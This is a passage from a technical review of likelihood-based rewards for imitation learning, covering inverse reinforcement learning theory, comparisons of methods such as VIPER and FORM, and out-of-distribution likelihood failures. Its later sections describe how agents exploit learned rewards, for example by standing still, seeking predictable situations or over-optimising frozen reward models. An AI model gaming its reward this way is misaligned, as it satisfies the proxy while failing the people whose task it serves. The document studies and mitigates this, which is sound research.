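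In tests with five expert runs per task and no recorded actions, SMILING reached the expert's performance and beat every alternative on five of six tasks. No method matched the expert on the sixth task, which was to make a humanoid sit. The main alternative was Discriminator Actor-Critic (DAC), a more data-efficient relative of GAIL. On Cheetah-run, DAC learned faster at first but began to oscillate strongly after two million steps, and SMILING overtook it before three million.

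Later work has mostly reused these designs. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to pairs of successive states for robots that walk and handle objects. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses a single denoising error without expert and agent labels, as DiffAIL does, and adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model.

### Frozen or co-trained?

A frozen reward is simpler to use. VIPER can score a frame once and store the result, while FORM must recompute the reward each time it reuses an old transition, because its model of the agent has changed. The argument for relearning the reward is that only a reward that changes with the agent can have the expert's full mixture of behaviours as its optimum. Researchers on both sides report that their own method works better, but some of their comparisons are fairer than others.

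| Comparison | Reported advantage | How the baseline was set up |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER and AMP | VIPER did better overall | Same reinforcement learning algorithms |
| XIPER and two classifier methods | XIPER did better on most tasks | Same algorithm, but one baseline trained for half as many steps |
| FORM and GAIfO | Similar without distractions, FORM better with them | Same algorithm, similar networks, tuned penalty |
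| DRAIL and DiffAIL | DRAIL did better on five of six tasks | Wide search over DiffAIL's settings on the noisy pushing task |
| SMILING and DAC | SMILING ended ahead on five of six tasks | Same algorithm and network design |

Yang and colleagues stopped the one XIPER baseline early because it had settled on mediocre behaviour, so the shorter training probably made little difference. The comparison between VIPER and AMP has a more serious weakness. VIPER's reward includes an exploration bonus, and its agents' behaviour collapsed without it. Escontrela and colleagues describe AMP's reward as the classifier's error. If AMP had no such bonus, part of VIPER's advantage may come from exploration and not from using a likelihood.

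Frozen likelihoods can also depend on irrelevant details. In the Atari game Pong, the expert videos always showed the opponent's score at zero, and VIPER's agent tended to behave erratically once the opponent scored. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made the agent more stable. Classifiers are probably more vulnerable, because they need only one reliable difference between expert and agent to succeed, but training on likelihood also gives a video model no information about which parts of the picture matter.

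FORM and SMILING offer a sensible compromise, since they freeze the model of the expert and relearn only the model of the agent. Their weakness is the extra computation this takes. Both worked with short lists of numbers describing the body, and doing the same for VIPER would mean continually retraining a second video transformer while the agent practises. The extra computation is easiest to justify where outcomes are random or variety in the expert's behaviour matters, but the benchmark comparisons hardly test such cases because they mostly measure success at the task.

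## Does a likelihood reward capture what the expert wanted?

A likelihood reward captures exactly what the expert wanted if nothing in the environment is random and the probability that she takes a course of action rises exponentially with how much she values the result. The log-likelihood of a run then equals the expert's reward for that run, minus a constant. An agent that maximises the log-likelihood will look for the run she wanted most, even if she seldom managed it herself. Real experts and environments depart from these assumptions, and some departures change what the reward favours.

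### When log-likelihood equals the expert's reward

The result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each run by its features, such as the miles driven on each type of road, and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them. Their model has to produce the same average features as the expert's runs. Many distributions over runs would satisfy this, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the features require. If each action always has the same result, that distribution is

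```
p(run) = exp(R(run)) / Z,     so     log p(run) = R(run) - log Z
```

R is the expert's reward for the whole run, and Z is a normalising constant, as in the energy formula. Because Z is constant, maximising log p is the same as maximising R. Runs with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as probable.

A pure likelihood reward is highest for the most probable run, so it pushes the agent towards that run even though the expert hardly ever produces it. For example, if someone tries to make a coin land heads and succeeds 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, and they would be very happy with it. Whether the agent's narrow behaviour is a fault therefore depends on whether the expert varied their behaviour on purpose or by mistake.

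The formula also shows what the reward for a single step contains. Let V(s) summarise the prospects from situation s: the logarithm of the sum of exp(future reward) over every possible continuation. Then

```
log p(next situation | s)  =  reward for this step  +  V(next situation)  -  V(s)
```

The two V terms are a shaping bonus, so they don't change which run is best, but they give the agent immediate feedback on whether its prospects have improved. This may be one reason likelihood rewards can guide an agent long before it completes a task.

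Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. After discarding some trips, they learned the weights of 22 road features from a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the most probable route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. So the formula describes drivers reasonably well, at least on a road network, where a turn almost always takes the driver onto the intended road. Better route predictions are weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, since a habit can be as predictable as a preference.

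### Where the equality breaks

In a random environment, the probability of a run also depends on luck. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for this case multiplies exp(R) by the probability of each outcome given the action, so

```
log p(run)  ≈  R(run)  +  sum of log-probabilities of the outcomes  -  log Z
```

The middle term is why the agent at the junction always waits, although the driver usually drives on.

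The approximation also mispredicts choices between gambles, because it weights an action by the average of exp(R) instead of by the average reward. Suppose a person can take a certain reward of 1 or a coin toss for 0 or 2. The average rewards are equal, but exp(1) is 2.72 while the average of exp(0) and exp(2) is 4.19, so the model predicts that she will gamble 61 percent of the time. If she chose each option equally often, we would wrongly infer that she preferred certainty. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the restriction to deterministic environments one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. The standard remedy is maximum causal entropy, which models each choice using only what the expert could know when she made it. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it reduces to the original formula when the dynamics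 are deterministic. Maximum causal entropy corrects the inference of R, but a reward equal to the log-probability of the next frame still depends partly on luck.

Experts also make systematic errors, but the formula treats mistakes as noise, so the best option is always the most frequent one. A driver with an outdated map may take the slower road every day, and the reward will then favour that road. People's errors are often systematic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people value the near future more inconsistently than standard models assume, and are often sensitive to risk where the models assume indifference.

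Even when an expert's errors are pure noise, the level of noise is unknown. A more general formula is p(run) ∝ exp(βR), where β is large for a precise expert and small for a careless one. The log-likelihood is then βR minus a constant. A fixed β changes only the scale of the reward, which matters when the designer adds an exploration bonus or a task reward to it. But if β varies, it distorts the reward itself. For example, if an expert works at β = 4 in the morning and β = 1 when tired, the same preference produces a log-likelihood difference four times as large in the morning.

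Video doesn't record the expert's actions, which can cause a different error. If every action leads to a different frame, the video loses no information about them. But if the expert likes eleven actions equally, and ten of them lead to the same frame while the eleventh leads to another, the probabilities of the ten add up. Their shared frame then scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats more than the other frame.

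### Frequency is not importance

If an expert performs a step correctly nine times in ten and slips once, the log-likelihood of the correct act exceeds that of the slip by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The difference is the same whether the slip spills some water or injures someone.

Under the exponential formula, the two cases could not occur equally often. If an injury were 10 units worse than the correct act, the expert would cause one only about once in 22,000 attempts. People do take more care when more is at stake, so frequency contains some information about importance. But how often they slip also depends on how hard the step is and how tired they are, so a surgeon may fail more often at a hard, vital step than at an easy, trivial one.

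The mismatch is harmless as long as the agent only has to choose between the correct act and the slip, because the correct act still scores higher. It matters when the agent has to weigh the slip against other departures from the expert's usual behaviour. If the expert picks up a tool with her left hand 999 times in 1,000, breaking this habit lowers the agent's reward by ln 999, or 6.9 nats. If the agent could keep the habit only by making the dangerous slip three times, it would slip, because the three slips together lower the reward by only 6.6 nats.

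For accidents that never occur in the expert data, the penalty depends mostly on how the model generalises. A thousand recordings without an accident are compatible with a true rate of one in a thousand, which would produce no accidents about 37 percent of the time, and also with a rate of one in a billion. The first rate implies a penalty of about 7 nats and the second about 21, regardless of how bad the accident would be.

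### Many goals fit the same behaviour

One could infer the expert's reward function instead of using the log-likelihood as the reward, but behaviour rarely determines a unique reward function. Ng and Russell showed this in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These functions include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

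Perfect behaviour shows only which option is best. If an expert makes random mistakes, how often she makes each one also shows how much worse that option is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) makes this precise for Boltzmann-rational experts, who choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its long-run value). Anyone who knows such an expert's exact policy, her environment and how much she discounts future rewards can work out how her reward ranks every possible policy, even if they guess β wrong. The rewards that remain possible differ only in ways that don't affect this ranking, such as by a shaping bonus.

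This guarantee depends on knowing how the expert turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose.

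A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not help. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot separate a person's goals from their exact opposites. Other pairs that explain nothing are also among the simplest:

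| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always behaves as the person does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A likelihood reward closely resembles the second pair. It is higher when the agent does what the expert usually does, so it counts her regular mistakes as part of her goal.

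The argument is weaker where Armstrong and Mindermann claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. They support this claim informally, by pointing to the detail in human biases and to disagreement about what is rational. The reversal argument doesn't depend on it. They conclude that inference needs normative assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People seem to share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

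Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in a post on Arbital, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to infer a person's goals given unlimited computing power and complete data about what they would do in any situation. It is still hard if the system is meant to do better than the person rather than just reproduce their behaviour, because it then needs a model of the person's mistakes to decide which parts of the behaviour to keep.

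### How much does a wrong model of the expert matter?

Even a nearly correct model of human behaviour may not give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022 that small errors in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, would do little harm, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed.

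Suppose an algorithm assumes that a reward keeps 0.99 of its value for each step of delay, when the right figure is 0.98. The expert's behaviour cannot rule out a shaping bonus based on a potential of 1,000 in one room and zero elsewhere, because at 0.99 the bonus cancels out. At 0.98 it leaves (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 units every time the agent enters the room. If the true rewards are about 1 per step, the agent will mainly try to visit that room. A smaller error in the discount rate has the same effect if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for small errors in the model of the environment and in the observed behaviour. Errors in the observed behaviour matter because a designer always estimates behaviour from a limited number of recordings.

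These are worst cases. A method that searched only for small rewards would never produce a potential of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their results, provided the true reward isn't excluded. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors, but more accurate models caused smaller ones. Shah and colleagues tried another approach, learning the expert's biases from data, and met significant practical difficulties.

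Skalse and Abate also point out that an inferred reward can misstate the expert's motives and still produce good imitation, and most of the video experiments require only good imitation. A wrong reward becomes a serious problem when the designer wants the agent to handle changed conditions or outperform the expert, because the agent then has to act where the expert's behaviour gives no direct guidance.

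### AIRL and changed dynamics

Suppose a robot's charger is on its left, and the expert always presses the left button to reach it. A reward for pressing left explains this behaviour as well as a reward for being at the charger. If someone swaps the wires so that the left button moves the robot right, only the second reward still leads the robot to the charger. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that, without restrictions on the reward, none of the standard models of behaviour guarantees a reward that works after any change in dynamics.

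Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, restricts the reward so that it depends only on the state. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier, but one with a particular form:

```
D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))
f = g(s) + γ h(s') - h(s)
```

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s, s' is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. When the agent matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f equals the log-probability of the expert's action. According to the maximum-entropy formula, this log-probability is the reward for the step plus γV(s') − V(s). The network g can therefore learn the reward while h learns V. The designer then discards h and uses g to train agents in the changed environment.

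For g to equal the true reward up to a constant, the expert must follow the maximum-entropy formula, the original environment must be deterministic, and the true reward must depend only on the state. The last condition excludes, for example, an expert who also wants to save effort. Any two states must also be connected by a chain in which each pair of neighbouring states can follow directly from some common state. An environment that strictly alternates between two groups of states fails this condition, because a constant can then move between g and h without changing f. AIRL also needs recorded actions.

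A likelihood reward on observations avoids the problem with the buttons because it scores what happens, not which button the agent presses. Under the maximum-entropy assumptions, an exact likelihood would also handle a door that is now locked. The detour was already possible, so its log-likelihood still equals the expert's reward for it minus a constant. A new door is harder to handle, because walking through what used to be a wall had zero probability, however much the expert would have liked to do it. AIRL's g could still assign a high value to the room beyond, because it scores places rather than moves between them.

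### Can the agent surpass its expert?

The new door also shows the main obstacle to surpassing the expert, because a better method that no expert has used gets a low likelihood. But an agent can still improve on the expert by using the expert's own methods more reliably. Suppose each of several players finds the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among four bad ones. A model of their games gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each bad move 0.1, so an agent that always makes the most probable move always makes the best one.

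In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in chess. They trained language-model-style transformers on online games between players rated below a certain limit. The models received the moves as text and were never told the rules. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves, and rated the models on 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish.

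At a temperature close to zero, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied data. In common positions, moves were more uniform when the data included stronger players. If stronger players' remaining mistakes are mostly shared, a majority vote cannot remove them.

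Their theory supports this explanation. Sampling from the model without lowering the temperature amounts to picking an expert at random for each move, and they prove this can't beat the best expert when all experts are equally represented. Choosing the most probable move can beat the best expert if the experts make independent errors or are good at different things. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from avoiding occasional blunders.

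The same process makes shared errors more frequent. If 60 percent of players fall for the same trap, an agent that always makes the most probable move falls for it every time.

A likelihood reward also favours probable behaviour, but over a whole run instead of one move at a time, so the chess results only partly apply to it. An agent rewarded for the likelihood of an entire game might make a weak move to reach a position where both players' later moves are easy to predict. Nobody trained an agent on such a reward in these experiments.

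Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show a model removing errors and are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond the experts'. To find such solutions, an agent needs an incentive to try behaviour to which the model assigns a low likelihood. The task reward in Diffusion Reward could provide one if it outweighs the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, but the designer must then be able to recognise success without comparing the behaviour to the expert's.

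## How can an agent exploit a likelihood reward?

An agent exploits a likelihood reward when it makes its observations more probable under the model of the expert without doing the task better. Often the easiest way to do this is to stop moving, because a frame identical to the last one is easy to predict. Researchers have seen some of these failures in agents trained on likelihood rewards, and others only in image models or with different kinds of learned reward.

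| Failure | Cause | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Unchanged frames are easy to predict | VIPER's agents |
| Seeking predictable situations | Random outcomes each have a low probability | Named as a risk for VIPER |
| Wrong details in the reward | The model scores details the task doesn't need, or loses ones it does | VIPER's agents and video model |
| High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs | Simple images can be more probable than the training data | Image models |
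| Over-optimising a frozen reward | Training steers the agent towards the reward model's errors | Other learned rewards |

### Standing still

Escontrela and colleagues saw the first failure on RLBench's simulated robot-arm tasks. Their video model gave high likelihoods to runs in which nothing moved, and the resulting agents rarely moved or touched anything. They suspect this happened because adjacent frames in the demonstrations hardly differ. RLBench controls the arm at a high frequency, so the frames are close together in time, and the arm speeds up slowly at the start.

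Suppose 80 percent of the expert's frames are identical to the one before, and the other 20 percent are split equally between four possible movements. Standing still gets a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22 nats per frame, while any particular movement gets ln 0.05, or −3.00. Over 100 frames, an agent that never moves gets −22 nats, and an expert who moves 20 times gets −78. The agent does best by choosing the most probable frame every time, even though the model's probabilities are correct.

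To address this, the researchers kept only every fourth frame, both when training the video model and when computing the reward. If changes in the example are independent, the arm stays put over four steps with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so standing still now earns −0.89 nats per scored frame. The wider spacing also makes a stalled arm easier to tell from one that is about to start, because four frames now reach back 12 steps instead of 3.

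Subsampling helps only if the expert's movements are fairly predictable. In the example, standing still remains the best choice at any step where no single movement has a probability above 0.41. Sparser frames could also miss brief events, such as the moment a gripper touches an object. VIPER's standard reward includes an exploration bonus, so the bonus alone was probably not enough to get the arms moving.

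When Escontrela and colleagues replaced VideoGPT with BYOL, whose reward depends on its prediction error, agents also often settled into a stationary pose that earned a high reward. BYOL makes one prediction for each situation, so it predicts poorly when several continuations are possible, and its predictions become inaccurate after a few steps. A motionless body has only one continuation, so it was probably the easiest thing to predict.

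Escontrela and colleagues expect agents to stay still on many tasks if the model has no context. The reward would then depend only on how common a frame is in the expert's videos, so an agent could find the most common pose and hold it. They don't report an experiment testing this, but they found that longer context windows improved performance, with diminishing returns.

### Seeking predictable situations

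An agent can keep moving and still avoid anything hard to predict, as the agent at the junction does by always waiting. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge this risk for VIPER. If a demonstrator fumbles whenever she reaches into a cluttered drawer, the model spreads its probability over many possible frames there. The agent may then get more reward for staying away from the drawer, even if the task is to take something out. No experiment in their paper isolates this effect.

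Theories that describe the brain as minimising prediction error face a similar objection, known as the dark-room problem. If animals act only to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal that expects to eat and move around would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising.

A likelihood reward has some of the same protection, because its model is trained on an expert doing the task. If the expert never stopped in a dark corner, the model should assign a low probability to going there. But the agent is penalised mainly while entering the corner. The model scores each frame given the last few, and once those all show the dark corner, it assigns a high probability to another frame of it.

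Suppose the agent loses 20 nats by entering the corner, then receives −0.1 nats per frame there instead of the −1.5 it would receive per frame of normal work. It makes up the loss within 15 frames and is 1,380 nats ahead after 1,000. Discounting future rewards makes this less attractive. A longer context window helps only until the entry drops out of it, and even while the entry is in context, the model has no examples of what the expert would do next.

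A density-ratio reward removes the incentive to stay in the dark corner, because a model of the agent's own behaviour soon predicts the corner just as well as the expert model does. The two models' log-probabilities then nearly cancel, but the agent is still penalised for entering. Diffusion Reward is more directly exposed to this failure than VIPER, since it gives a higher reward wherever the video model's predictions vary little. However, Diffusion Reward also gives an extra reward for completing the task, so the agent has a reason to leave.

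### Too much detail, or too little

A likelihood reward scores everything the model predicts, whether or not it matters to the task. This is probably why VIPER's Pong agent played erratically once the opponent had scored. The opponent never scored in the expert videos, but an agent in training often concedes points, and the reward for every later frame then includes the log-probabilities of a scoreboard the model was not trained on.

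Fluctuations in the scoreboard's log-likelihood can hide the effect of good play. If four codes on the scoreboard each fluctuate between −1 and −5 nats, the reward can change by 16 nats without the agent moving its paddle. The agent gains nothing from its erratic play, so this is more a noisy reward than an exploit.

Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard in every Atari game. Masking is easy when the irrelevant detail stays in one corner of the screen and the designer knows about it. It would be much harder in a kitchen, where the light, the crockery and the view from the window change. In Pong, masking the scoreboard also hides the record of who is winning. The researchers suggest fine-tuning a large video model instead of training one from scratch, which might make the reward less sensitive to unfamiliar details.

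The opposite problem occurred in Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Escontrela and colleagues report that a code that is too small can fail to represent the ball. The reward then cannot depend on whether the paddle is in the right place to hit it. An agent could earn a high reward by moving the paddle like an expert, even if it missed the ball. It would lose some reward later, when bricks that should have disappeared were still there.

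A finer grid of codes would preserve the ball but fit fewer frames in the model's context. With a 32 by 32 grid, the number of codes that now covers 16 frames of an Atari game would cover only four. Escontrela and colleagues warn that short contexts make agents short-sighted, so the designer has to choose between preserving small objects and including enough past frames.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

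A likelihood reward can't be assumed to be safe by default, because a generative model may not assign low likelihood to data unlike its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this problem is common for images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

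Glow is a normalizing flow, a network f that converts each image reversibly into a sample of Gaussian noise. This gives an exact density:

```
log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det(df/dx)|
```

The second term measures how much f stretches the space around the image. The table gives results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

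| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

Each image contains 3,072 values, so the average house number scored about 2,290 nats higher than a new image from the model's training distribution. A single-colour image scored about 6,120 nats higher. The first term of the formula was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the second was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow in which the second term was the same for every image, and house numbers still scored higher.

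They found the same pattern with other pairs of image sets and with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another, much as VideoGPT predicts codes. But the pattern doesn't hold in both directions. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. For example, samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 have an average log-density of −1.42 under that Gaussian, while samples with the same mean and half the variance average −1.17. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference of 0.25 nats per dimension adds up to 768 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of real images by making them greyer, which reduces their variance.

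*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) offers a related explanation, that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, the proposed correction uses an ordinary compression program to measure complexity:

```
corrected score = log-likelihood under the model + compressed size
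```

with both terms in bits per dimension. A plain image has a high likelihood but a small compressed size, so it loses most of its advantage. This amounts to a density ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in place of a model of the agent.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how a model can assign a very high density to a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. Natural images lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels, and the number of dimensions varies between surfaces. If one region has a thousand times the density of another but a billionth of the volume, it has only a millionth of the probability. This would explain why a flow trained on pictures of clothes gave higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images it would hardly ever generate than to its own samples.

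Researchers now largely agree that raw image likelihoods are unreliable for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but they disagree about why. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites some studies that attribute the problem to errors in the fitted model and others that attribute it to low-level features shared by different image sets. Researchers also disagree about whether better models would help. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood is not inherently flawed. They matched leading detection methods by using a good diffusion model to model a pretrained encoder's representations instead of the images themselves.

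*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is more pessimistic. In one of its tests, a model of the training data got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it was made less accurate. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows do at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. Proposed corrections continue to appear, including *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), but *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that most of them reduce the model to one or a few overall scores.

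It isn't clear how much of this applies to VIPER. Its model scores compressed codes, which removes some low-level detail, but the compression network learned to rebuild pictures, not to recognise their content. VIPER also scores each frame given earlier ones, so a sudden switch to a blank picture would probably get a low score. The dark-corner example suggests that the later blank frames could still score well.

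### Why optimisation finds these inputs

A model's samples seldom include these high-likelihood images, because sampling produces each kind of image in proportion to its total probability. An optimiser searches for the highest likelihood, however rarely sampling would produce it. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) compared sampling with optimisation in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. They took partly noised images and, instead of sampling, steered the diffusion model's denoising towards highly probable results.

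On CIFAR-10, each steered image had a likelihood at least as high as that of any of 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image, whatever the noise level. But the steered images were less realistic. With models of higher-resolution images, steering produced blank, cartoon-like or blurred images, depending on the noise level at which it began, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

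Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blurring raised it more. An agent can therefore improve its reward gradually instead of having to find a blank image by chance, because each step towards a simpler picture raises the reward a little and makes the next step easier to find. Across 1,344 face images, likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. Six in seven of those images were deliberately blurred, which probably strengthened the correlation.

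An agent can only produce images that its environment allows. It cannot blur the scene, but a robot with a movable camera could point the camera at a blank wall, and a robot with a fixed camera might move its arm out of view. The agents in VIPER's benchmarks have little control over the background, which may be why the reported problems involve stationary poses and scoreboards instead of blank images.

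### Continued training against a frozen reward

The same reasoning applies to any learned reward that stays fixed while an agent trains against it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a statistical account for language models trained on human preferences. Write the learned reward as

```
learned reward = true value + error
```

A reward model with a small average error on its test data can still be a poor guide for an agent, because the agent searches for behaviour with a high learned reward, which includes behaviour that the model greatly overrates. Suppose many candidate behaviours are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The average error is 0 for a random candidate, 1.5 for the highest-scoring of 10, and 3.2 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

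Liu and colleagues identify a second problem. As the agent changes, it produces behaviour that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so the model's accuracy on that data becomes an increasingly poor guide to its accuracy on the agent's current behaviour.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured this in a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward is a scorer trained on pairs of videos, one labelled better than the other, rather than a likelihood. The generator also learns directly from the scorer's gradients, which is usually much faster than an agent's trial and error. The results are therefore evidence about frozen learned rewards in general, but not about how quickly a likelihood reward would fail.

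With no other constraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by 100. Continuing to train the generator on real videos slowed the decline:

| Updates | Learned reward | Videos with substantial motion (%) | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The reward rose while motion and image quality fell, though the damage varied between runs. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a generator trained on a fixed reward still had almost all of its motion by step 500, but its imaging quality had dropped to 60.01.

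There is less evidence for likelihood rewards. VIPER's agents reached nearly expert scores on the Control Suite with a frozen video model, so collapse is not inevitable there. In the Dream2Reward experiments, which are closer to robotics, agents exploited a frozen progress model by earning high rewards without closing the microwave.

### Ensembles, pessimism and updated rewards

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their outputs, so that a mistake by one has less influence. Averaging works only if the models make different mistakes. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, and images of house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images, by nearly the same margin as with a single model.

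A pessimistic reward also uses the disagreement between models. Liu and colleagues write it as r − λs, where s measures uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. In this example, s is the standard deviation across five models and λ is 1.

| | Log-likelihoods from five models | Average | Standard deviation | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar frame | −5, −5, −6, −5, −4 | −5 | 0.6 | −5.6 |
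| Unfamiliar frame | −1, −2, −1, −15, −1 | −4 | 5.5 | −9.5 |

The pessimistic reward ranks the familiar frame above the unfamiliar one, reversing the order given by the average. If all five models had given the unfamiliar frame −1, there would be no disagreement to penalise, and the agent would still seek that frame out. Nalisnick and colleagues tested averaging without a penalty for disagreement, so their result doesn't rule out pessimism for generative models.

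Adding pessimism to a method like VIPER means the designer has to train and run several video models. The penalty for disagreement between the reward models also works against the exploration bonus, because Plan2Explore rewards situations where its own predictors disagree, and both kinds of disagreement tend to happen in unfamiliar places. Too much pessimism would also discourage a good new method that no expert has shown.

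Su and colleagues instead keep updating the reward as the generator changes. This also failed when they always pushed the generator towards a fixed high score. The share of videos with motion first rose to 84–90 percent, then fell to 17–19 percent. The nearly static videos scored well on consistency from frame to frame, much as a motionless robot scores well under a video prediction model.

The CoRe method gives the scorer ten updates on fresh samples for every update of the generator. The scorer also trains on low-quality real videos, so that it doesn't merely learn to separate real from generated. The reward stops pushing the generator to score higher once its video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt. Two more terms keep the generator's videos close to real ones, and the features the scorer uses close to those of real videos.

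After 600 steps, CoRe's main run had not collapsed, and its average over six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. But its imaging quality was lower than at the start (64.40 against 67.91), and two runs in the appendix with the same kind of target and anchor averaged only about 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step. The evidence that CoRe prevents collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model with limited data.

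This remedy needs adapting for a likelihood reward. CoRe trains its scorer to rank the generator's samples below good real videos, but a generative model is ordinarily trained without negative examples. Training the expert model on the agent's videos would make the agent's mistakes more probable and so raise their reward. The designer has to fit a separate model to the agent's behaviour and subtract its log-likelihood from the expert model's, as FORM does, or train the generative model partly as a classifier, as DIFO does.

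DIFO's advantage over a frozen denoising reward is some evidence that updating the reward helps, but updating is not a complete defence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

Ensembles and pessimism have a more basic limit with likelihood rewards, because they only address errors in the model. In the standing-still example, five perfect models would all assign the highest probability to an unchanged frame, so the agent would still not move.

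## Does the reward carry over to new tasks, bodies and scenes?

A likelihood reward can still work after small changes to the task, body or scene, but there is little evidence that it works after large ones. VIPER's reward has trained a robot arm on a task that the video model's training videos showed only another arm doing, although they showed the first arm doing other tasks. A similar reward has helped agents on tasks missing from the training videos, but those agents also received a reward for success. If the agent's body has a different shape from the expert's, the designer may need an extra network that redraws the agent to look like the expert.

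### A familiar arm on a familiar task

Escontrela and colleagues trained a single video model on RLBench demonstrations of 23 tasks by a Sawyer arm and 30 by a Franka Panda arm, with 20 tasks common to both. They then used the model's likelihoods to train the Franka on a task that only the Sawyer had performed in the training data, and the Franka learned it.

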